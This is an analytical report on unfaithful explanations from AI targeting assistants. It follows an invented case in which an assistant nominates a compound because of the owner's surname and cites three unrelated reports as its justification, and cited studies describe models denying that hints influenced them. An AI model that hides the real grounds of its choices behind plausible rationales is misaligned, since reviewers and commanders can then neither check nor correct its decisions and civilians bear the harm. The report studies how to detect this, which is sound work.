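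These figures concern the grounds for the nomination, but the reviewer also needs to know about the target. Suppose that 80 per cent of properly grounded nominations are sound, compared with 30 per cent of those that rest on an improper cue. Before the reviewer reads any rationale, the chance that a nomination is sound is 75 per cent. At a disclosure rate of 25 per cent, a rationale that mentions no improper cue raises this to 76 per cent, and one that mentions such a cue lowers it to 62 per cent. These estimates use the rationale only as evidence of whether the nomination rests on an improper cue. The reports it cites may contain much more evidence about the compound, but the reviewer would learn that by reading them.

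### Predicting the model's answer to a changed case

An incomplete rationale may still give its reader some idea of how the model works. Researchers test this by asking whether the reader can predict what the model would do in a changed case, a property they call simulatability. In the invented case, a reader of compound C's justification would expect the assistant to drop C if the three reports disappeared and to keep it if the owner had a different name. Both predictions would be wrong.

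Simulatability once had a stricter meaning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) required that a person be able to take a model's inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Rudin's three-rule model for predicting arrests would meet that standard, but no language model could. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed tests that an opaque model could also pass. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

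Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiments that isolated the effect of the explanations. Trained undergraduates studied 16 examples of a model's decisions and predicted its decisions on new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The model had got half the cases wrong, so participants could not succeed just by giving the right answer. Of five methods, only two clearly helped, each in one setting. A method that estimates how much each feature counted raised participants' accuracy by 11 percentage points on income data. Another, which shows a similar known case, raised it by 9.5 points when participants predicted the effect of an edit. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

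*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found that the plausibility of a language model's explanation to people was unrelated to how well it predicted the model's other answers. In one example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries seldom eat pork, then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. On yes-or-no questions, predictions based on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

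The best recent evidence for explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models short profiles, for instance of heart patients or employees, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a similar profile, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

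gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent of the original errors. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent on this measure. A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, so they contained something specific to the model that made the decision. This is close to the comparison Wang requires before crediting an explanation.

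Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved. In the income task, though, changing education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changing sex, race or age did not. A reviewer who tests only for ethnicity and religion could therefore miss an ordinary factor that the rationale misdescribes.

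The kind of explanation matters too. In June 2026, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Three small open models answered the first question in each pair, and another model, GPT-5-mini, predicted their answers to the second. The table shows how much each kind of explanation improved its predictions:

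| Explanation of the first answer | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, found by altering the input | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential single words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A final justification is closest to the reasons written after the answer, which did little to improve predictions of a model's answers. Step-by-step reasoning improved them more, but much of that gain came from information about the passage. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage described an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one, so GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern one was founded. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions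 of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

Both 2026 studies used language models as the predictors, and these may not read explanations as people do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictors on classifiers' decisions, half of them wrong, so always giving the correct label would have scored 50 per cent. On several datasets, predictors given only a task description and the category names scored above 70 per cent, and explanations added little. Poché and colleagues suspect that the predictors mostly solve the task themselves. When the researchers hid the category names, the best-scoring explanations were those that revealed them. Mayne's and Hong's studies subtract the score without explanations, which corrects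 for lucky guesses but not for predictors that ignore the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested human users alongside language models, and an armed force would need to do the same with analysts.

Prediction also works better for some outputs than others. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that a reader may be able to predict what a summary will include but not its wording. Similarly, a reviewer could predict which of six compounds an assistant will choose, but could hardly predict the text of an intelligence assessment.

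### Five checks on the assistant

A reviewer with access to the assistant can change the case and ask again instead of predicting the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this. An AI agent notices an odd response, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses to each version and compares how often the behaviour recurs. For example, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A full investigation cost one or two dollars.

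A reviewer could adapt the method to compound C with five checks. The times below are rough estimates, which assume that an answer takes a minute and that the software can run 30 at once:

| Check | Answers needed | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | 30 | 2 minutes |
| Shuffle the order of the compounds | 30 | 2 minutes |
| Remove each cited report, then all three | 120 | 8 minutes |
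| Replace the owner's name with three others | 90 | 10 minutes |
| Ask for reasons to nominate a rival | 1 | 10 minutes |

Repeating the question shows how consistently the assistant makes the same choice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so one run is weak evidence of how firm a choice is. If the assistant nominates C in 24 of 30 runs, the true rate probably lies between 63 and 90 per cent. But the assistant could choose C every time because of a surname, so even 30 identical answers would not show that its grounds are proper.

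Running the model repeatedly also gives a reviewer more rationales to search for a mention of the surname. At a disclosure rate of 25 per cent, ten rationales that did not mention the surname would lower the chance that the model had used an improper cue from 10 to 1 per cent, but only if disclosure varied independently from run to run. It may not, because every run starts from the same prompt, and whatever led the model to omit the surname once could do so each time.

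Shuffling the list reveals whether compound C's position affected the choice. The reviewer can also ask, in separate conversations, whether C should have priority over E and whether E should have priority over C. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models sometimes argue for "yes" to both questions in such a pair. If the assistant does that here, neither argument is a reason to prefer either compound. But a consistent ranking is little evidence about whether the surname affected the choice, because the surname stays with C wherever it appears.

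Removing a cited report tests whether the nomination depended on it. If nothing changes, the report was probably not decisive, unless another document repeats its claim. If the assistant no longer makes the nomination, the report mattered, but other things may have too. The result applies only to that assistant and that kind of file. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) checked several kinds of explanation against models' behaviour and found that how faithful the explanations were depended heavily on the model and the task.

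Of the five checks, only the name swap would expose the reason for choosing C. It takes longer because the analyst must find every spelling of the name, and a single missed mention in an intercepted call could hide the effect. Karvonen and colleagues found that trivial rewording can change an output for no apparent reason, so that a story's heroine is called Anna instead of Sarah. As a control, the analyst should therefore also make a harmless edit, such as a new date format, and check whether it shifts the nomination as much as the new name does.

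Asking for reasons to nominate E shows whether the case for C is unusually strong. It may also turn up reports that the reviewer had not opened, though each needs checking. It does not show why the assistant chose C. When Chen and colleagues made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, predictions based on those explanations were right 38.2 per cent of the time, against 83.4 per cent for its normal explanations. A reader could discover that difference only by testing the model on further questions.

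The analyst should run every check in a new conversation, because an earlier nomination can influence the model's answer, and models seldom acknowledge such cues. Running the case with a new name is also better than asking the assistant whether the new name would have altered its choice. In work by Karvonen and colleagues, models became much better at such predictions only after special training.

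### Why passing the checks is not proof

A nomination can pass all five checks and still rest on something improper. With thirty answers to each version, a reviewer would usually detect a fall in nominations from 80 to 40 per cent but miss a fall from 80 to 70. The checks also cover only the changes the reviewer thinks of. If the assistant reacted to a neighbourhood, or to a surname and a dialect together, swapping the surname alone might change nothing. For this reason, Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that vary one feature at a time.

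Suppose the checks catch 60 per cent of nominations that rest on an improper cue, and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others. At a disclosure rate of 25 per cent, 842 of 1,000 nominations would have a clean rationale and pass the checks. Thirty of them, or 3.6 per cent, would still rest on an improper cue. That is a much larger improvement than the rationale alone provides, but the checks take about half an hour per nomination, or more than 500 hours for all 1,000.

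Software could run most of the checks before the reviewer opens the file. At Karvonen and colleagues' prices, the computing for 1,000 nominations would cost one or two thousand dollars, though target files are longer than most of their prompts. The reviewer would then spend time only on flagged nominations and on the evidence, which the checks do not test. If an assistant nominated a family home because of three mistaken reports and cited all three, it would pass every check.

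## Intelligence analysis standards applied to model rationales

Intelligence agencies had to judge written reasons long before language models could produce them. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the US rules for doing so to a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress passed a law on the quality of intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now sets out the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

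### The nine tradecraft standards

Under Directive 203, an analyst's report should:

1. Describe the sources, data and methods behind its judgments, and how good they are.
2. State how uncertain the main judgments are, and why.
3. Separate intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgments.
4. Assess plausible alternative explanations.
5. Be relevant to its readers and address the implications for them.
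6. Argue clearly and logically, and acknowledge significant contrary information.
7. Explain whether its judgments differ from earlier ones, and what led to any change.
8. Make accurate judgments.
9. Use visual material where it helps.

Some of these standards come with detailed rules. "Likely" must mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and "unlikely" 20 to 45 per cent. Analysts must state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what would follow if it proved wrong.

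ODNI issued the directive in 2007 and replaced it in 2015. Later amendments covered annual training and the official who handles complaints about analysis, and did not change the nine standards. The most recent approval listed on the government web page *IC Analytic Standards* is from June 2023, and no revision from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive in July 2026, but ODNI no longer updates that site, which carries a notice that intelligence policies are under review.

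### Sources under Directive 206

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, also requires analysts to supply a numbered note whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgment depends on one. Background reading that did not affect the analysis belongs in a separate list. Each note should point to the most original source, which helps prevent three summaries of one informant's story from being counted as three independent sources. ODNI encourages a short statement of which sources matter most to the main judgments.

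The rule about dependence comes close to requiring citation faithfulness. The watch list would need a note because compound C's nomination depended on it. Nobody could honestly list the intercepted call among the most important sources, because removing it lowered the chance of nomination by only 0.01.

But the rule has an exception for time-sensitive or unit-level military operations. Analysts may issue a report without full sourcing and add the rest up to 30 days later, by which time the strike may be over. Directive 206 also covers only the types of report that each agency lists, and neither directive mentions target nominations, so a nomination may fall outside both.

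ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to design and use AI, "when relevant", so that their staff can comply with the standards in Directives 203 and 206. Staff remain accountable for conclusions they draw with AI's help and must be able to reject its findings. According to Federal News Network, a separate standard from December 2024 covers how to cite material from generative AI. Such a citation would identify a passage as written by a model without explaining what led the model to write it.

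### Grading the justification for compound C

The assistant's justification lists three reports and little else, so a grader would mark it down for stating no uncertainty and considering no alternatives. The analyst can fix both problems by pasting the nine standards into the prompt and asking for a new version.

Suppose the new version of the rationale gives "likely" as the probability that compound C holds weapons, along with the age and origin of each report. It states the assumption that the intercepted call came from C and not from the house next door. It also includes the possibility that C is a family home with many visitors, explains why compound E came second, and notes that this is the first assessment of C. The new version is better because the reviewer now knows about the doubt over the call, but it still omits the surname, which still determined the choice.

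*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapts a form that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to grade analysts, with scores from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). On that scale, the new version might receive these marks:

| Standard | Grader has only the text | Grader knows about the surname | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources and methods | 2 | 0 | The watch list and the name match are missing |
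| 2. Uncertainty | 3 | 1 | The stated basis for "likely" is not the real one |
| 3. Evidence and assumptions | 2 | 0 | The deciding assumption, that a shared surname shows a link, is missing |
| 4. Alternatives | 2 | 1 | The reasons for ranking E second did not determine the ranking |
| 5. Relevance | 3 | 3 | |
| 6. Clear argument | 3 | 2 | The argument is clear but leaves out information that affected the judgment |
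| 7. Change from earlier judgments | 2 | 0 | An old watch-list entry reappears as a new assessment |
| 8. Accuracy | No mark | No mark | The answer depends on what is inside the compound |
| 9. Visual material | 2 | 2 | |

Another grader might give slightly different marks, but the largest drops would probably be on the same standards. A model can meet the standards on uncertainty, alternatives and clear argument largely by writing the right kind of sentence. The standards on methods, assumptions and changed judgments concern how the model reached its judgment, which a grader cannot check from the text alone.

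Even a well-phrased estimate can be badly wrong about the target. In the earlier example, only 30 per cent of nominations that rest on an improper cue are sound, so an analyst who knew that the nomination rested on the surname should write "unlikely" instead of "likely".

The seventh standard is especially hard for a language model to meet. If the assistant nominated E yesterday and C today, it can easily give a reason for the change, such as a new drone report, even if the true cause was a software update or random variation between runs. An assistant that starts a new conversation may also have no record of yesterday's nomination unless the software provides it.

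### Scores for model-written analysis

No published study appears to have scored a language model's text against the nine standards. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* demonstrates its scorecard on a fictitious system. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit proposes research on how to verify a model's compliance.

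McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, describes what an AI tool would need to do to meet the third and fourth standards, but reports no test results. The tool would have to cite its source documents, mark exact quotations, and separate facts from descriptions of them. In his example, a surveillance team records that a suspected spy drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should report those facts before suggesting that the suspect was trying to evade surveillance, and should cite a source for treating such driving as a sign of evasion. If a new report established that someone else had been driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusion.

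A reader can check most of McMahon's requirements. His requirement that judgments and alternatives "make sense" tests plausibility, and the justification for compound C would pass it. He also wants agencies to adopt the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's principle that explanations correctly reflect the system's process for generating an output. That principle requires faithfulness, but he does not describe how an analyst would test for it.

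The closest published scores come from research on cyberattacks, and they mostly measure writing quality. In *AURA* (2025), a system wrote justifications for blaming an attack on a particular group, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored them from 1 to 10 for fluency, clarity, coherence and informativeness. GPT-4o received only the justification itself, so its scores could not reflect whether the evidence supported the accusation or had led the system to make it.

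*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) comes closer to analysts' work, with tasks that run from sorting 488 articles to drafting a report. According to the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), analysts judge the results on criteria that include whether a report's confidence is appropriate. But GPT-4o grades the descriptions of attackers and causes, for qualities such as relevance, accuracy and coherence. The researchers' own system, using OpenAI's o3-mini, often averaged more than 4.5 for describing an attack's root cause. That score does not show whether a description faithfully reports the model's grounds or was composed afterwards.

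Coherence is a poor guide to whether an explanation is right or a recommendation will work. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models adjust computer settings to improve performance and explain why each change should work. In the task where the models had little information about the underlying causes, their changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In the other task, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their changes succeeded. The explanations were coherent in both. These are two narrow computing tasks, and the combined gap of 61 points is uncertain (33 to 91). The findings may still be relevant to targeting, because an assistant that ranks compounds from a few reports also has little information about what is inside them.

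### Human analysts rationalise too

People also give reasons that did not influence their choices, so a defender of language models can fairly object to a test that human analysts would fail. The classic evidence is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In one of their experiments, passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The order of the options also influenced the models that Turpin and colleagues tested, and the models' explanations did not mention it.

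Nisbett and Wilson also compared participants' explanations with the guesses of observers who knew only what had happened in the experiment, and found them much alike. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying common ideas about what causes what, without any special access to their own reasoning. People could still be right, for instance when the real influence was obvious and seemed a likely cause. Wang's test similarly compares a model's rationale with one from a copy that received only the finished decision.

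Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, reviewed studies of expert judgment in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In one study, experienced horse-race forecasters predicted results from 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about each horse, chosen from a list of 88. Their accuracy stayed about the same as they got more facts, but their confidence rose. Other studies worked out statistically which information had driven experts' judgments and compared the results with the experts' own accounts. The experts overrated factors that had mattered little and underestimated how much they had relied on a few main ones.

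These experts were civilians, and Heuer argued, rather than showed, that the lesson also applies to intelligence analysts. If he is right, a human analyst could also nominate compound C because of a surname, cite the three reports, and sincerely believe that the reports were the reason.

### Making the argument checkable

Directive 203 asks analysts to be aware of "their own assumptions and reasoning", which psychological research suggests they can do only in part. But most of the tradecraft standards do not depend on self-knowledge, because they require an argument that other people can check. Suppose a colleague checking the human analyst's case for compound C discovers that the call came from the house next door. The case then loses one of its three supporting reports, whatever first drew the analyst to C. If the other two are too weak, the nomination should fail.

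The remedy works because the analyst has to defend the written argument, not the hunch. McMahon cites Thomas Fingar, who put Directive 203 into practice, as saying that analysts routinely dissect one another's views. For a similar check that analysts can do alone, Heuer recommended asking how a conclusion would change if one critical piece of evidence proved wrong.

The standards do not always work. Heuer warned that an impression can outlast the evidence that created it, so an analyst may keep a conclusion after losing the evidence for it. People also struggle to apply the standards consistently. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman) reports two controlled experiments that found limits on how reliably the criteria can be used to assess intelligence reports. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) questions whether ODNI's scoring method is reliable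 or measures the right thing.

### Whether the remedy carries over to a model

Colleagues can check a model's argument as easily as a person's by opening the three reports, disputing the assumption about the call and proposing alternatives. They can also rerun the model with the name swapped, a test that would not work on an analyst who remembers the first decision.

Questioning is a weaker check on a model than on an analyst. An analyst may rationalise again, but usually remembers the exchange and may approach the next file differently. Models have followed hints and then generated denials that the hints influenced them, and a correction in one conversation does not necessarily carry over to the next. If a colleague corrects an assistant for treating a surname as evidence, the assistant may rely on one again the next day unless someone changes its instructions, its data or the model itself.

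Volume is another problem, because the standards assume that people can read a fair share of what analysts write. Directive 203 requires each agency to run a programme that evaluates its products. Suppose an evaluation office grades 20 of the 1,000 nominations that a system produces in a day, and 1 per cent of them rest on a surname. The chance that the sample contains at least one is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

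On four days out of five, the office would grade none of the ten affected nominations. On the fifth day it would grade one, and might still give it good marks because the text omits the surname.

Asking several analysts also gives less protection against error when they all use the same model. *Artificial Intelligence for Analysis*, an article published by the CIA, says that analysts think "idiosyncratically" and that these differences add to their collective insight. If three analysts each have a 20 per cent chance of mistaking a converted school for a barracks, and their errors are independent, all three will do so in 1 case in 125. If they use the same assistant, all three could make the mistake in as many as 1 case in 5, and their agreement would look like corroboration. Using models from different developers might help, but only if the models' errors differ.

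The error could also be mistaken for evidence if the assistant's assessment of compound C enters a database and a later search retrieves it as a report on C. Directive 206 guards against this by pointing analysts to the original source, and Directive 505 requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced data. But agencies may omit the notice for operational or security reasons, which would often apply to targeting.

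An error that an assistant repeats can be easier to correct than the separate prejudices of ten analysts, each of whom would need a different correction. If a tester finds that surnames influence the assistant's nominations, the flaw affects every nomination it makes, and the developer may be able to correct them all at once.

### Reporting tests as the method

To meet the standards that depend on how a judgment arose, an agency could report test results instead of relying on the model's own explanation. For compound C, the description of methods required by the first standard might state that the assistant nominated C in 34 of 40 runs, but in only 12 when a surname from the same community replaced the owner's. This would disclose the assumption about the surname, as the third standard requires.

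The same approach could explain a changed judgment. If the assistant chose E yesterday and C today, software could run yesterday's prompt through today's model several times to allow for random variation. If yesterday's prompt still produces E, new information in today's prompt probably caused the change. If it now produces C, the model itself has probably changed. The agency would need to keep each prompt in full.

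A person must still be responsible for the conclusion. McMahon worries that analysts will find it hard to separate what a tool suggested from what they think. He proposes adding a rule to Directive 203 requiring those who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The public text of the directive contains no such rule.

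For compound C, an agency could apply McMahon's rule by giving a second analyst the six files without the nomination or the owners' names. If that analyst also chose C and could defend the choice from the reports, a commander could question the person who made the case. This would take far longer than reading the assistant's paragraph, and a force that bought the assistant to save time might be reluctant to allow it.

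## Unfaithful explanations and the reasonable military commander

A commander who approves an attack on compound C is responsible under the law of war, whether a person or software picked the target. The rules concern the target, the expected harm to civilians, and what the commander did to find out about both. They predate software that generates reasons for its recommendations, and they do not cover explanations.

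### The rules on approving an attack

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but many of its rules on attacks still bind them as customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states.

Article 52 allows attacks on objects only if they are military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A family compound would normally qualify only through its use, for example as a weapons store.

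Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and attackers who are unsure whether a house or school has a military use must presume that it does not. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule about people applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information. On that reading, an attacker may act without being certain of a person's status. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt is needed for either rule to apply.

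Article 57 puts duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which covers the staff who prepare a nomination as well as the commander who approves it. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The United Kingdom defines feasible as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Swapping a name and rerunning the assistant might take ten minutes, which is feasible the day before a planned strike but probably not when a rocket launcher is about to move.

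Sullivan argues in a Lieber Institute article that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing the basis for its nomination. But a commander can also verify compound C by watching it, whatever the assistant's reasons were.

The grounds matter more under another paragraph of Article 57, which requires a commander choosing among military objectives that offer a similar advantage to attack the one that would probably endanger civilians least. Suppose compounds C and E both hold weapons, but E is empty at night and a family sleeps in C. An assistant that preferred C because of a surname would have led the commander to the wrong target, even though C was a military objective. The United States has said that this duty is not absolute, since it applies only when a choice is possible.

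### From Rendulic to Galić

In October 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to evacuate and devastate Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they did not follow far. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg concluded that, in hindsight, the destruction had not been militarily necessary. It still acquitted him on this charge because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him, though it convicted him on others. It held that a faulty conclusion was not criminal if the facts could justify the action "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities". This reasoning gives less protection to an officer who approves a target nomination without exercising judgment than to one who judges wrongly.

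The phrase "reasonable military commander" became common in large part because of a committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. In discussing proportionality, the committee's 2000 report observed that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage and civilian injury differently. The committee suggested that the reasonable military commander's weighing should be used. The report was advice to a prosecutor, so it does not have the authority of a judgment.

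The same committee considered whether leaders were responsible when they had relied on a bad target nomination. On 7 May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency as a target but got its location wrong, and the databases that should have exposed the error listed the embassy at its old address. The committee thought the aircrew bore no responsibility. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

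This is probably the closest precedent for a commander misled by a nomination, but the committee also wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. It added that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate. That reasoning fits scattered errors better than a fault that recurs whenever a certain surname appears.

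The Yugoslavia tribunal turned the standard into a judicial test in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They took a similar approach to targets, holding that an object should not be attacked unless the attacker could reasonably believe, on the information they had, that it was contributing to military action. They also held that a "wilful" attack on civilians includes a reckless attack but not a negligent one. The case concerned a long campaign of sniping and shelling, so the judges had no reason to consider a commander whose advisers had misinformed him.

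A German case is closer to that problem. In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein called in an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, in Afghanistan. His staff had repeatedly asked an informant whether civilians were present, and he had said that only insurgents were there. The strike killed scores of people, many of them civilians. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims for compensation and found no culpable breach of duty, because Klein had used the means of reconnaissance available to him. The court accepted his reliance on a source whose motives he could not inspect. But asking an assistant the same question several times is a weaker check than his staff's repeated questioning of the informant, because whatever misled the assistant is still in the prompt.

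### Information reasonably available

Several states attached statements to the Protocol to protect commanders from hindsight. Canada declared that commanders must decide on information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time", and that nobody may judge them on what came to light later. Germany made a similar statement, and the United Kingdom referred to information "from all sources". The US Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's legal guide, requires good-faith decisions based on the information available at the time. Since July 2023 it has also required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless that information indicates that they are military objectives. Earlier editions stated that customary law contained no such presumption.

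These statements do not settle whether a test result is "available" if nobody ran the test. On a narrow reading, the available information is what the commander's staff had in front of them. On a broader reading, it also includes what they could have obtained with reasonable effort. The duty to verify favours the broader reading, because verifying means seeking information one does not yet have. For compound C, anyone who opens the prompt can see the watch list, but finding its effect on the nomination requires rerunning the prompt without it.

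### US policy on human judgment

The Pentagon's main rule on human judgment is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive also requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. This makes people responsible for the explanation, so the model's own account would not be enough unless someone could show that it was right.

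The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". An assistant that ranks compounds as targets does not fire weapons, so the Pentagon could treat it as exempt. The directive would then cover a missile that selects its own target but not software whose recommendation persuaded a person to launch one. The directive also reproduces the department's broader ethical principles for AI, under which personnel should exercise appropriate judgment and care and have an appropriate understanding of the technology.

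In June, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not mention explanations. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risk that a rapid update would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, as it did when it approved its revised targeting doctrine in April.

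Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes that doctrine's warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and its rule that commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war whatever automated tool they use. But the doctrine also expects AI to compare target data from several platforms "to corroborate veracity". If the software that nominated compound C also corroborated the reports on it, the commander could mistake the output of one system for two independent checks.

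Congress may go further by defining "appropriate levels" of human judgment, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would try to define it by requiring that human operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system keep records of "target selection data and logic". The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the final bill was still unsettled in October, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

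The word "logic" would need a careful definition if the rule applied to nomination software. Otherwise, a supplier could store the final justification for every nomination and call it the logic, even though those justifications may not have produced any of the choices. Storing the full prompt, the retrieved documents and the exact model version would be more useful, because an investigator could use them to rerun the nomination.

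### Four approvals of compound C

Suppose the commander opens the three cited reports in each of the following cases. The justification is unfaithful every time, because the reports did not determine the assistant's choice. In the first three cases, the assistant chose compound C because of its place in the list, and in the fourth because of the owner's surname.

| Cited reports | Was approval reasonable? | Did the unfaithfulness matter in law? |
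|---|---|---|
| True and sufficient | Yes, if the expected civilian harm was not excessive | Only for the choice between C and another lawful target |
| True but too thin | No | Not by itself, but it may explain the mistake |
| False | Depends on whether feasible checks would have exposed them | Hardly |
| True, but the surname decided the choice | Depends on whether the reports suffice without the assistant's preference | Yes, if the preference helped to settle a doubt or the surname lowered the standard of proof |

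In the first version, yesterday's drone video shows men carrying rockets into the compound, the caller names the building, and the informant has seen the weapons stored there. The commander has verified a military objective, even if the reason for looking at it first was arbitrary. The justification may still leave out who lives there, and the commander has to find out before judging proportionality.

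In the second version, the video shows visitors after dark, the caller mentions a delivery, and the informant is repeating a rumour. All of this is true, but it would also fit a family with many relatives. The commander should presume the house is civilian, and approval would be unreasonable even if the assistant had relied on exactly these reports.

The unfaithful justification can still help cause the error. Suppose the three reports leave an even chance that C holds weapons. The commander treats the assistant's choice as a separate assessment of the evidence, and assumes the assistant is three times as likely to pick a compound with weapons as one without. The commander's estimate then rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but it should have stayed at 50, because the choice came from the order of the list.

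In the third version, the video shows another compound, the call came from the house next door, and the informant lied. The Rendulic and Klein cases suggest that a commander who used the available checks and was deceived acted reasonably. A commander who approved without comparing the video's coordinates with the map would be much harder to defend. A faithful rationale would have led to the same mistake, because the assistant would have relied on the false reports. If one of the reports did not exist, a commander who never tried to open it would clearly have failed to verify.

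The answer in the fourth version depends on how strong the reports are. If they are as strong as in the first version, compound C is a military objective, even if its owner was suspected for a bad reason. If they are weaker and the assistant's preference made the difference, the commander has in effect counted a surname as evidence. A commander who knew this and approved anyway could not reasonably claim to have resolved the doubt.

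The surname raises a further issue that an arbitrary position in a list does not. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists a ban on adverse distinction among the rules of customary law. Adverse distinction means applying the law of war less favourably to people because of characteristics such as religion, national origin or birth. A force that accepted thinner evidence against some families than others would arguably break that rule. Even a careful commander could not see the pattern in a single file, because finding it would require comparing many nominations or rerunning them with the names swapped.

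### Relying on an untested rationale

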